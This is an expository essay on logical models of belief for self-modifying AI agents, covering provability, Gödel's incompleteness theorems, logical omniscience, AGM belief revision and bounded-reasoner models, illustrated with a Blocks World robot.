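# Modelling the deductive beliefs of self-modifying AI agents

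## Beliefs as the theorems of a changing theory

Deductive models of belief describe an agent by the sentences it accepts and a set of rules for deriving further sentences from them. The agent believes whatever the rules can derive. The approach belongs to logic-based artificial intelligence. Bolander (2003) explains in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* that such systems represent facts internally as logical sentences and reason by constructing formal proofs from them. A self-modifying agent is harder to model this way because it can edit the sentences it accepts, replace the whole theory, or rewrite the program that derives new sentences.

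*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why proof is particularly attractive for such an agent. If every rewrite carries its own small, independent chance of disaster, the chances add up over many rewrites. A proof carries no such chance at each step, provided that its axioms are true. The post acknowledges that the paper's formal agents are very far from any realistic AI, but defends them as a simple case that one ought to be able to solve first.

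### A robot with three sentences

Consider a robot in a Blocks World, a toy setting that Bolander uses throughout his first chapters. It stores three sentences:

- On(dotted, black)
- On(black, floor)
- On(white, floor)

The robot also has one rule, which lets it derive the matching "then" part from a general conditional and a sentence that matches the "if" part. Because the robot has stored no conditionals, it cannot apply the rule, and it believes exactly the three sentences. If asked whether the black block is on the dotted one, it cannot answer.

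Suppose we add a fourth sentence to the robot's store, ∀x∀y (On(x, y) → ¬On(y, x)), which means that if one thing is on another, the second is not on the first. Applying the rule to this sentence and On(dotted, black) yields ¬On(black, dotted). Two more applications yield ¬On(floor, black) and ¬On(floor, white), so adding one sentence increases the robot's beliefs from three to seven.

The stored sentences are the robot's *axioms*, and together they form its *axiom base*. A *proof* is a finite derivation from axioms by the rules. *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten, 2005) describes a proof as a finite tree whose leaves are axioms. A *theorem* is a sentence that has a proof. The axioms and the rules make up a *theory*, T. The *belief set* contains everything the agent believes according to the model, which here means all the theorems of T. Bolander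 calls a belief explicit if it is an axiom and implicit if the agent would have to derive it.

He also suggests that an agent should store each newly proved theorem as a further axiom. This enlarges the axiom base without changing the belief set, and is harmless as long as the agent only adds axioms and never deletes them. If the robot drops On(dotted, black), it also loses its belief that the black block is not on the dotted one, because that belief has no other proof. Had the robot stored that belief as an axiom, it would still hold it after losing the grounds for it.

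A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. If the robot adds On(black, dotted), its theory becomes inconsistent, because it already proves the negation. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an agent with full classical rules would then believe everything, though the robot's single rule is too weak for that. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. If somebody lifts the dotted block off the black one while the robot is looking elsewhere, the robot's original theory is still consistent but no longer sound, because one of its four sentences is now false.

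The robot's theory cannot express anything about proofs. Logicians usually use *Peano arithmetic* for that, the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include a principle of induction for every property that the language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are therefore infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

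### Reasoners and systems

Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987) uses one formalism for both an agent's beliefs and a theory's theorems. Bp means "the reasoner believes p" when he discusses people and "p is provable in the system" when he discusses mathematics. The second use is Gödel's, from the German *beweisbar* ("provable"). Smullyan's results about reasoners therefore also hold for any system that meets the matching conditions.

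Smullyan ranks reasoners by how much they believe about their own beliefs. A type 1 reasoner believes every tautology (every sentence true by its propositional form alone), and believes q whenever it believes both p and "if p then q". A type 2 reasoner also believes that its beliefs have this second property. A type 3 reasoner is also "normal", meaning that if it believes p, it believes that it believes p. A type 4 reasoner also believes that it is normal. Smullyan shows that the ranking ends at type 4, because a type 4 reasoner already believes that it meets all the conditions for type 4. Peano arithmetic, treated as a system, is of type 4, and Smullyan takes it to prove only truths.

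This is a strong idealisation. There are infinitely many tautologies, so even being of type 1 implies, in Smullyan's words, "something like immortality on the reasoner's part". He has in mind a reasoner programmed to reach each consequence sooner or later. Horsten discusses a similar proposal for people, on which Peter can prove φ if he knows axioms and rules from which a finite derivation of φ exists. The derivation can be of any finite length, so Peter counts as able to prove theorems that he would not live to reach. Whether belief should be closed under consequence in this way is a separate dispute.

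An agent that changes its mind raises a further difficulty, unrelated to computing power, because Smullyan's B has no date. It covers everything the reasoner believes, has believed or will believe, and Smullyan counts a reasoner as consistent only if that whole collection is consistent. A robot that believes On(dotted, black) on Monday, sees the block moved, and believes the negation on Tuesday is inconsistent by this definition, though it updated its belief correctly. Later in *Forever Undecided* he introduces dated beliefs, writing Bₙp for "the reasoner believes p on day n". He uses them in a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, but they also suit an agent that deletes axioms. Its theory on each day has its own theorems, and the parallel between believing and proving holds for each day separately.

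### Belief and knowledge as operators

Suppose somebody adds a striped block to the robot's world and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot ought to ask where the striped block is. Bolander points out that to do this, it must register that it does not know. Sentences about blocks alone cannot express this. The robot needs a *belief operator*, B, where Bφ states that the agent believes φ, or a *knowledge operator*, K, where Kφ states that the agent knows φ, which requires φ to be true. With K, the robot can represent its own ignorance as K¬K On(striped, white), which means "I know that I do not know the striped block to be on the white one".

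Five axioms recur in logics of belief and knowledge. Two of them are traditionally called K and T, which is confusing because K also denotes an operator and T a theory.

| Axiom | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | An agent that believes a conditional and its "if" part believes its "then" part |
| T | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true |
| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation |
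| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | The agent believes that it believes what it believes (positive introspection) |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | If the agent lacks a belief, it believes that it lacks it (negative introspection) |

Axiom T separates knowledge from belief, and most logics of belief leave it out. The *rule of necessitation* accompanies the axioms: if φ is a theorem, then so is Bφ. This rule applies only to what the theory proves, whereas the formula φ → Bφ would make the agent believe every truth.

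How safe the necessitation rule is depends on whose theory it belongs to. Perlis (1988) observes in *Languages with Self Reference II* that the theorems of a theory of belief can be read as the agent's own conclusions or as those of an observer reasoning about the agent. On the first reading, necessitation means that the agent notices what it has proved. On the second, it means that the agent believes everything the observer can prove. Suppose that the dotted block hides the white one from the robot, and that an observer's theory contains On(white, floor) as an axiom. Necessitation would then ascribe to the robot a belief about a block it cannot see. An observer who uses the rule must therefore restrict it to logical truths and laws that the agent also accepts.

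### How a theory can refer to its own proofs

The operators B and K apply directly to sentences. Arithmetic has only formulas about numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can refer to its own proofs only if numbers stand in for sentences. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the construction. A coding scheme assigns a number to every string of symbols, and ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for the code of φ. A proof is a finite text, so it has a code as well. A program can check whether the number n codes a proof in T of the sentence with code m, and if T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, it has a formula Prf(n, m) that it proves when this relation holds and refutes when it fails. The *provability predicate* is then "there is a number y such that Prf(y, ⌜φ⌝)", usually abbreviated □φ, or □_T φ where the theory matters.

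For Peano arithmetic and stronger theories this predicate meets three conditions, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated in 1939 and Martin Löb later streamlined:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because every proof in T has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ, and T can prove that this always works. Proving the third requires carrying out the argument for the first inside T, which takes about a dozen pages.

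In terms of belief, these three conditions are the rule of necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4. Adding them to Smullyan's type 1 reasoner gives a type 4 reasoner. Formulas that don't express provability can also meet all three. One of the chapter's exercises asks the reader to show this for "x is the code of a sentence", which clearly doesn't describe what an agent believes.

We also need the *diagonal lemma*: for any formula F(x) about numbers, there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ F(⌜S⌝). The proof uses a function, *diag*, that takes the code of a formula A(x) and returns the code of the sentence formed by replacing x with A's own code. Let D(x) be the formula "F holds of diag(x)", and let S be D(⌜D⌝). Then S means that F holds of diag(⌜D⌝), which is the code of D(⌜D⌝), and D(⌜D⌝) is S itself. Sentences like S are called *fixed points*.

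The most famous example takes "is not provable in T" for F, which gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by the first condition and ¬□G by the equivalence, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove G. With all three conditions, we can formalize this reasoning in T, so T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, where ⊥ is a plain falsehood such as ¬(0 = 0) and ¬□⊥ therefore expresses the consistency of T. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, hence G, and would be inconsistent. So no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

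The remaining axioms therefore cause problems when □ replaces the operators. Axiom D is true of any consistent T, but T cannot prove it, because T would then prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. T also cannot prove Axiom T as a general principle, because by Löb's theorem it proves □φ → φ only where it already proves φ. Axiom 5 is false of a consistent T. Such a theory does not prove ⊥, so negative introspection would require it to prove ¬□⊥, which it cannot do. The robot with seven beliefs could determine what it fails to believe by going through the list, but a theory that includes arithmetic has infinitely many theorems and cannot check them all.

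Smullyan gets his fixed points from a story. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, a native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner accepts the rules of the island, it believes k ↔ ¬Bk, where k stands for "the native is a knight". A type 4 reasoner that believes this and also believes in its own consistency becomes inconsistent. The visitor can avoid this by doubting the rules of the island. A theory that contains arithmetic cannot reject an equivalence of this form without giving up arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma derives it from arithmetical axioms.

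### Three kinds of self-modification

The mildest change is to *add or delete an axiom*, as the robot did with its fourth sentence. In a theory that can refer to its own proofs, the formula □_T is about proofs from one particular list of axioms. If the agent adds an axiom, its beliefs become the theorems of a new theory T′, but □_T still describes provability in T. If the new axiom is ¬□_T ⊥, then T′ proves that T is consistent but, unless T′ is itself inconsistent, does not prove its own consistency.

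An agent can also *replace the whole theory*, including its language and rules. In a 1997 passage that Bolander quotes, John McCarthy argued that human-level AI must be able to introduce new modalities (ways of relating to a proposition, such as hoping or intending) when it needs them. If belief and knowledge are operators, each new modality requires extending the language and adding axioms for it. Bolander prefers to treat knowledge as a predicate that applies to names of sentences, partly because he can then define several such notions, including common knowledge, in the agent's existing language. After a replacement, the old theorems may have no counterpart in the new theory, or may need translating first. Set theory, for instance, proves every theorem of Peano arithmetic, but only under a translation of numbers into sets.

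The third kind *replaces the program that searches for proofs* and leaves axioms and rules alone. If the new program also finds every proof eventually, the belief set, as the set of all theorems, stays the same, and only the order in which theorems are proved changes. Smullyan suggests thinking of a mathematical system as a computer that proves propositions one after another, and he writes Bp < Bq for "p is proved before q". For an agent that must act by a deadline, that order may matter more than anything else about its theory, but the undated B does not represent it. A defective search program may miss theorems. It may also report a sentence as proved when it has no proof, and then the agent acts on a sentence outside the belief set that the model assigns to it.

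### Calculators and rule tables

It is not obvious where self-modification begins, and readers argued about this in the comments on the 2013 MIRI post. One held that any agent that takes in information constantly modifies itself. Another remarked that a pocket calculator would then count as self-modifying, though not in any interesting sense, and a third asked what the difference is.

The best answer in the thread used Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A calculator changes the contents of its memory but never its table, whereas a self-modifying machine gives itself new rules. An objector pointed out that a universal Turing machine reads another machine's table from its tape and imitates that machine, so its own table stays fixed even when it imitates a machine whose table changes. He added that one can stack such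 imitations indefinitely, so he saw no obvious way to formalize the distinction.

The robot is a small example of the same blurring. Its fourth sentence is stored in memory, like a number in a calculator, but the robot would behave identically if it had instead acquired a second rule, "from On(x, y), derive ¬On(y, x)". Whether it learned a fact or changed its rules therefore depends on how we describe it. This is tolerable for a deductive model, provided that the modeller states which layer stays fixed and counts changes relative to that layer.

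For safety, one commenter proposed an agent that can edit its database of beliefs but not its thinking algorithm or its decision algorithm, which contains its ultimate goal. He recognized that this design has a weakness, because the goal makes sense only in light of certain beliefs, and those can change. For example, if the robot has the permanent goal of building a tower that contains every block, and it deletes the axiom that the white object is a block, it will build a shorter tower without having changed its program.

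## Deductive closure and logical omniscience

The robot with three stored sentences believes that the dotted block is on the black one, but it cannot derive "the dotted block or the white block is on the black one", because its only rule applies to conditionals and the robot has none. Under most formal theories of belief, the robot would still count as believing the second sentence. These theories assume *deductive closure*, which means that a belief set contains every logical consequence of its members. An agent that believes all logical truths and all consequences of its beliefs is *logically omniscient*.

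### Why possible worlds make an agent omniscient

Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the logic of belief in 1962, gave an account of belief that does not mention proofs at all. Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, presents it in its modern form. A model contains a set of possible worlds, each of which settles whether any given sentence is true. It also contains a relation of accessibility: a world v is accessible from w if v is compatible with everything the agent believes at w. The account then needs one clause for belief:

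Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

Suppose the robot has not seen where the striped block is, and two worlds are compatible with its beliefs. In one, the striped block is on the floor, and in the other, it is on the white block. The dotted block is on the black block in both worlds, so the robot believes that the dotted block is there. The robot has no belief about which of the two places the striped block is in, but it believes that the block is in one of them.

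Closure follows from the clause. Suppose the agent believes some premises that together entail ψ. Each premise is true at every accessible world. Because the premises entail ψ, ψ is also true at every accessible world, so by the clause the agent believes ψ. The argument does not depend on the agent's reasoning or on the length of the shortest proof of ψ. The agent also believes every logical truth, because a logical truth holds at every world. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that this includes tautologies of any length, however little time or memory the agent has.

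Changing the accessibility relation does not eliminate logical omniscience. Caie explains that axioms D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a restriction on this relation. Axiom D, for example, requires that each world have at least one world accessible from it. Removing all such restrictions removes those axioms, but the agent still believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs.

### Forms of omniscience

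Gogoladze (2016), in *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents*, lists six properties that logicians discuss under the heading of omniscience, including introspection. Three of them do most of the work in a deductive model:

- *Belief in all logical truths*: if φ is valid, the agent believes φ.
- *Closure under known implication*: if the agent believes φ and φ → ψ, it believes ψ. This is axiom K.
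- *Closure under equivalence*: if φ and ψ are logically equivalent, the agent believes both or neither.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. The robot's three sentences trivially satisfy closure under known implication, because they include no conditional. Yet the robot believes no tautologies, and believes On(dotted, black) without believing ¬¬On(dotted, black). An agent that believes whatever it considers at least 90% probable, with probabilities that obey the usual laws, believes every tautology and treats equivalent sentences alike. But in a fair lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, it believes of each ticket that the ticket will lose, and does not believe that all twenty will lose. Closure under known implication would require it to believe that all twenty will lose, since it believes every tautology of the form "if φ, then if ψ, then both φ and ψ".

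If an agent believes all logical truths and its beliefs are closed under known implication, then its beliefs are fully closed. If ψ follows from φ, then φ → ψ is a logical truth, so the agent believes it. By closure under known implication, the agent then believes ψ whenever it believes φ. Avoiding full closure therefore requires giving up at least one of the two properties.

Closure under known implication is stronger than the principle that philosophers usually defend for knowledge, although it seems the less problematic of the two. In the version given in Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, if you know P, and believe Q because P deductively implies it, then you also know Q. This principle applies only when somebody has drawn the inference, whereas a closed belief set contains Q even if nobody has.

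Closure under equivalence fails for a different reason. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England knew that England could avoid war with France (p). He had no concept of nuclear war, so he had no view about whether England could avoid nuclear war with France (q). But p is logically equivalent to p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q). The two are true at the same worlds, so on Hintikka's account William could not believe one without the other. Extra time to think would not have helped him, because he lacked the information he needed to start reasoning about q. Before an agent extends its own language, it is in William's position with respect to every sentence that uses the new vocabulary.

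### What kind of idealisation is it?

Stalnaker asked in 1991 what sort of idealisation logical omniscience is supposed to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defends it partly as an unrealistic but useful simplification. Physicists simplify in a similar way when they ignore friction where it makes little difference, but the computation that reasoning requires makes a great deal of difference to an agent that searches for proofs. Stalnaker also complained that computation makes no sense as an activity of a logically omniscient agent, which would have nothing left to work out.

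*Belief and Incompleteness* gives an example of the harm that can come from modelling another agent's beliefs as deductively closed. Two advanced AI systems both know the rules of chess. One remarks that the other must then know whether White can force a win, since the rules settle the question. The other agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. But neither knows the answer, because no foreseeable computer could search the whole game.

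Isaac Levi, one of the founders of the theory of belief change, instead took a belief set to contain what the agent is *committed* to believing. People usually fall short of these commitments. Levi's reading seems right as a standard for criticising an agent's beliefs, since an agent that accepts some axioms and denies one of their theorems has made a mistake. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because an agent acts on the theorems it has found.

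Others treat closure as a requirement of rationality, but not knowing a hard theorem does not seem irrational. Before anyone had proved that the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other axioms of set theory, a careful mathematician could reasonably have trusted one more than the other. Caie doubts that there is a single correct logic of ideal belief, and thinks that different idealisations suit different purposes.

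In his 1984 theory, Stalnaker derived closure from his account of belief. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. If two sentences are true at the same possible worlds, the same actions would satisfy one's desires if either were true, so the sentences express the same belief. Stalnaker then had to explain what anyone learns from a proof. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, defends his two-part answer. The first part is that deductive information is about sentences, so a mathematician learns from a proof that a certain sentence expresses a truth. The second is that deductive reasoning integrates dispositions, so that an agent that relied on p in some situations and on p → q in others comes to act on both together.

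Someone who understands the axioms and rules of arithmetic already has information that determines which sentences are theorems. If beliefs about sentences are also closed under deduction, that person already knows which sentences are theorems and can't learn this from a proof.

### One bad axiom

Suppose an agent's beliefs are deductively closed and include p, and a faulty rewrite adds ¬p. For any φ, p entails p ∨ φ, which together with ¬p entails φ. As soon as ¬p is added, the agent therefore believes every sentence, including every sentence about which actions are safe. In Hintikka's terms, no world is compatible with the agent's beliefs, so every φ is trivially true at all accessible worlds.

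There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language, though there are many inconsistent axiom bases. A robot with two conflicting reports about a block and a robot with a mistaken axiom of arithmetic need different repairs, but their belief sets are identical. A modeller who keeps track of the bases can describe what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *consolidation*, which removes enough of the more dispensable axioms to restore consistency. The belief set alone does not show which sentences to keep, because it contains all of them.

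Closure also implies that the agent cannot overlook an inconsistency. Gogoladze objects that the usual theories of belief revision assume this, whereas real agents often hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. A self-modifying agent has no general way to detect such conflicts. Doyle (1982), in *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, cites Alonzo Church's theorem that no program can decide, for every set of sentences in first-order logic, whether the set is consistent. The agent can search for a contradiction before it adopts an axiom, but if it finds none, it may only have stopped too early. Some models respond by dropping closure, and others adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

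### Revising closed sets and revising bases

A self-modifying agent edits its base, the set of beliefs it stores explicitly, and this base can't be recovered from its deductive closure. For example, the bases {p, q} and {p, p → q} have exactly the same consequences, but if the agent deletes p, it still believes q in the first case and not in the second.

The dominant theory of belief change nonetheless uses deductively closed belief sets. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. It has three operations. *Expansion* adds a sentence and closes the result under consequence. *Contraction* removes a sentence. *Revision* adds a sentence p while keeping the set consistent, and one can define it as contraction by ¬p followed by expansion by p.

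Contraction is the difficult operation because deleting p achieves nothing if the remaining beliefs imply it. AGM contraction therefore uses the largest subsets of the belief set that do not imply p, called remainders. A selection function chooses the best remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs that all the chosen ones share. Suppose the language contains only p and q, and the agent believes both. When it gives up p, there are two remainders: the consequences of q, and the consequences of p ↔ q. If the selection function chooses both, the agent keeps only the consequences of p → q. Logic alone does not determine which remainders the function should choose.

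Sven Ove Hansson and others apply the operations to the axiom base instead. The four bases below all have the same closure, so AGM represents them with the same belief set.

| Axiom base | Axioms left after giving up p | Does the agent still believe q? | If it regains p, does q return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | q | Yes | It never left |
| p, p → q | p → q | No | Yes |
| p, p ↔ q | p ↔ q | No | Yes |
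| p ∧ q | None | No | No |

The first three rows match the three outcomes that AGM allows, so an AGM theorist can reproduce them by giving each agent its own selection function. The difference between the agents then lies in how they choose rather than in what they believe. The last row has no AGM counterpart because it violates the *Recovery* postulate, under which an agent that gives up p and then regains it also regains all its original beliefs.

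This kind of contraction always satisfies Recovery on closed sets. A closed set that contains q also contains p → q, and this conditional does not help derive p. If a set together with p → q implied p, the set alone would imply (p → q) → p, which is logically equivalent to p. Every remainder is as large as possible, so it retains p → q, and adding p back therefore restores q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where contracting a deductively closed belief set plainly gives the wrong result. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. If the belief set is closed, the contraction kept the conditional "if she had a child, she had a son" and the matching one about a daughter, so the report restores both of the novel's claims with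 no evidence for either. If the beliefs are instead stored as a base containing "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", contraction removes both sentences and the report restores neither. The base gives the better result for an agent that is purging the output of a faulty component.

*In defense of base contraction* (Hansson 1992) describes the handling of repeated change as the most important advantage of bases. An AGM selection function belongs to one particular belief set, and the basic theory does not supply one for the new belief set that results from a contraction. This is a serious gap for an agent that expects to rewrite itself many times.

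Bases also have a drawback, as the last row of the table shows. Whether q survives depends on whether the agent stored p and q separately or joined them with "and", which may reflect only a programmer's habits. Doyle also doubted that agents with a broad view of the world have a base in any useful sense, because they have too many uncertain, interrelated assumptions for any subset to count as "the axioms". He thought such agents would have to preserve as much of their previous state as possible, although this can let groups of beliefs survive that support only one another. His doubt applies less to a theorem prover, which has a list of axioms in memory, whatever the significance of that list.

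### Knowing what one does not believe

AGM also requires that contraction by p change nothing if the agent did not believe p. To follow this rule, or to check that a deletion has worked, the agent has to recognise that it does not believe p. The robot can check by reading through its three sentences, but an agent whose theory includes arithmetic cannot check its beliefs this way.

The obstacle is that a program may be able to list a set without being able to decide it. A program *lists* a set if it eventually prints every member and nothing else, and *decides* the set if it correctly answers whether any given candidate is a member. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) starts from the idea of asking a knowing machine to tell us everything it knows, including what it knows about its own knowledge, and models the machine as the set it would list. A program can also list the theorems of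 arithmetic by generating proofs one after another, but no program can decide them if the theory is consistent.

Suppose that a program lists all of an agent's beliefs, and that the agent's arithmetical beliefs are the theorems of an undecidable theory. Suppose also that the agent has complete and correct negative introspection about them: it believes ¬Bφ exactly when it does not believe φ. We could then decide whether a given arithmetical sentence φ is a theorem by running the program until either φ or ¬Bφ appears, since exactly one of them eventually must. But no program can decide the theorems of an undecidable theory, so no such agent exists.

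*Negative Introspection Is Mysterious* gives a version of this argument, but its conclusion that negative introspection is "unacceptable across the board" is too strong. The paper grants that a finite database can manage it, since a failed query shows that the fact is absent. An agent with an undecidable theory can also correctly recognize many particular sentences as ones it does not believe, though it cannot do this for all of them. Hintikka's models with axiom 5 are consistent because they stipulate the agent's beliefs about itself without requiring a program to produce them.

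Doyle reached a related conclusion without appealing to computation. He stated that, under the ordinary rules of logic, no agent can be both deductively closed and *self-omniscient*, meaning that it has complete and correct beliefs about its own attitudes. He credited the proof to Richard Montague. If belief is a predicate of sentences and the agent accepts enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe L". If the agent doesn't believe L, then by self-omniscience it believes that it doesn't, and by closure it believes L, which is a contradiction. If it does believe L, then by closure it also believes that it doesn't, and this false belief contradicts self-omniscience.

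The two arguments rule out different agents. Doyle's argument applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power, but it needs a self-referential sentence like L. The computability argument doesn't need self-reference, but it applies only to agents whose beliefs a program can list. If belief is an operator and no sentence like L is available, closed and fully introspective belief sets exist. Konolige (1992) calls them stable sets and treats the beliefs of an ideal introspective agent as one.

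Stability alone does not make beliefs reasonable. Konolige notes that an agent whose only premise is p ∨ q has a stable set that contains p, which the premise does not support. The agent also cannot soundly derive "I do not believe φ" from its premises alone, so it has to get such sentences from assumptions about its own beliefs. Doyle's agents similarly depend on the absence of beliefs when they use default rules, such as "assume that a Quaker is a pacifist unless you believe otherwise". He cites a theorem by Raymond Reiter that no program can list all the conclusions such rules permit in a full logical language.

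## Agents that reach only some of the consequences

An agent without the time to draw every conclusion can hold contradictory beliefs and never find out. Gutsche, in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, a workshop paper from July 2026, describes someone who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends €100 a year on purchases, and believes that the subscription saves money. These beliefs contradict each other, because the discount is worth €100 a year and the subscription costs €120, but the person hasn't done the sum. The standard theory would imply that this person believes every sentence, which they don't.

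Logicians have proposed several models of such agents. They differ in what the agent stores, how it extends what it has stored, and which of the resulting sentences count as beliefs.

### Weaker rules, applied without limit

The simplest change is to give the agent fewer inference rules. Konolige did this in the *deduction model* of belief, the subject of his 1984 doctoral thesis. The agent stores base beliefs and has a possibly incomplete set of inference rules. It believes everything it can derive by applying the rules exhaustively. The Blocks World robot fits this model, with its stored sentences as base beliefs and *modus ponens* (from φ and φ → ψ, derive ψ) as its one rule.

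Konolige required each rule to have a fixed number of premises and a conclusion that a program can compute from them. *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert, 2000) points out that no such rule can have the absence of a belief as its premise, so these agents are incapable of negative introspection. It also observes that learning in Konolige's model only adds base beliefs. If a new sentence contradicts an old one, the agent believes both, and the model doesn't determine which one it should give up.

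Konolige also assumed that the rules are sound. Gutsche drops this assumption, which suits an agent that might install a faulty prover. In place of rules, each agent has a *closure function* Cn, where Cn(X) contains everything that the agent can infer from a set of sentences X. The function must meet three conditions:

- Cn(X) includes X.
- If Y includes X, then Cn(Y) includes Cn(X).
- Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X), so a second round of inference adds nothing.

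An agent's implicit beliefs are whatever its consequence operator, Cn, yields from its base beliefs. Cn may omit valid conclusions or include invalid ones. Gutsche shows that Hintikka-style models cover exactly the case in which every agent's deduction is complete. An agent that rewrites its prover keeps its base beliefs but adopts a new Cn.

Gutsche illustrates this with Alice, who sorts restaurants into cheap and expensive. She believes that a certain restaurant is cheap, that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive, that Bob considers a restaurant cheap if she does, and that any restaurant Bob considers cheap is expensive by her standards. These beliefs are inconsistent, but Alice does not notice because she applies a rule only when its premises and conclusion all bear on a single question, such as which of Bob's classes the restaurant belongs to. She never asks a question that requires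 both of her beliefs about Bob.

Gutsche also suggests a simpler restriction, on how Alice chains conditionals together, but this is less convincing. If Alice can still use modus ponens freely, two applications take her from "cheap" to "expensive". She then believes both and has merely failed to consider them together.

### Beliefs as answers to queries

Kaplan and Schubert model the agent as a program, which they call a *belief machine*. It has an internal state and two functions:

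- *TELL* takes the current state and a new sentence and returns the next state. The machine may accept the sentence, reject it, or accept it and discard some older beliefs.
- *ASK* takes the current state and a sentence and returns yes or no.

The agent believes φ if ASK returns yes for φ. The state can contain sentences, a map or a diagram. ASK must always halt, so a program can decide the belief set. An agent that believes every theorem of an undecidable theory must therefore also believe some sentences that are not theorems.

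These models are meant to capture what an agent can see to be true without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether Copenhagen is north of Rome will say they knew it all along, even if they had never considered the question. But when asked whether 97 is prime, they work it out and only then say that they know.

One of Kaplan and Schubert's example machines stores a list of *clauses*, which are disjunctions of simple sentences and their negations. ASK returns yes if each clause of the query is either a stored clause or a weaker version of one. Before the machine accepts a new sentence, TELL runs ASK on the sentence's negation. If the answer is yes, TELL removes enough stored clauses to end the conflict and then adds the new sentence. The machine therefore always accepts the new sentence, but it detects a conflict only when ASK can infer the negation, and this ASK can infer very little.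 Kaplan and Schubert write that someone who believes that Fido is a terrier, and that terriers are dogs, clearly believes that Fido is a dog. Their example machine could store both premises and still return no for the conclusion, because the conclusion is not a weaker version of either premise.

The model is designed for studying *simulative reasoning*, in which one agent predicts another's beliefs by feeding the other's known beliefs into its own machine. This method provably never gives a false prediction if the machine meets three constraints. First, telling the machine something it already believes must leave its belief set unchanged. Second, any belief set the machine can have must be reachable through a finite series of sentences, none of which displaces an earlier belief. Third, the order of the sentences in such a series must not affect the resulting belief set. The proof applies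 only when both agents have the same machine, so an agent that has rewritten its ASK function can't use the new one to work out what its earlier version believed.

A machine that can decide its own belief set can have negative introspection, because it can identify what it does not believe. But negative introspection can lead an observer who simulates the machine to false conclusions about its beliefs. Suppose a machine believes what it has been told, and also believes "I do not believe φ" whenever ASK returns no for φ. An observer who knows only that such an agent believes p will simulate a machine that has been told only p, and conclude that the agent believes "I do not believe q". That conclusion is wrong if the agent has also been told q.

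Kaplan and Schubert prove that some belief machines have no equivalent deduction model with finitely many rules. They match sentences with programs and construct a machine that, after being told one sentence, has finitely many beliefs if the matching program runs forever and infinitely many if it halts. If finitely many computable rules gave the same beliefs, we could list all the programs that run forever by applying the rules to each sentence and waiting until they yield nothing new, but no procedure can list those programs. If infinitely many rules are allowed, every machine that meets the first and third constraints and never rejects or discards anything has an equivalent deduction model.

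### Missing concepts

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *awareness logic* keeps the possible worlds and adds an *awareness set*, which contains the sentences an agent is able to consider. The agent's *implicit knowledge* is closed under consequence, as in Hintikka's account. The agent *explicitly* knows φ if it implicitly knows φ and φ is in its awareness set. William III, who had no concept of nuclear war, therefore need not explicitly know anything that mentions it. When an agent extends its language, its awareness set grows.

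The filter applies only to the conclusion, however, so it can credit an agent with too much knowledge. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives an example in which two students take a geometry exam that asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The proof requires three facts, one of which is that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles. One student is aware of all three, but the other is unaware of the fact about exterior angles and so can't finish the proof. Yet she implicitly knows the answer, since it follows from what she has learned, and the question makes her aware of the proposition that the angle is 30 degrees. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows it.

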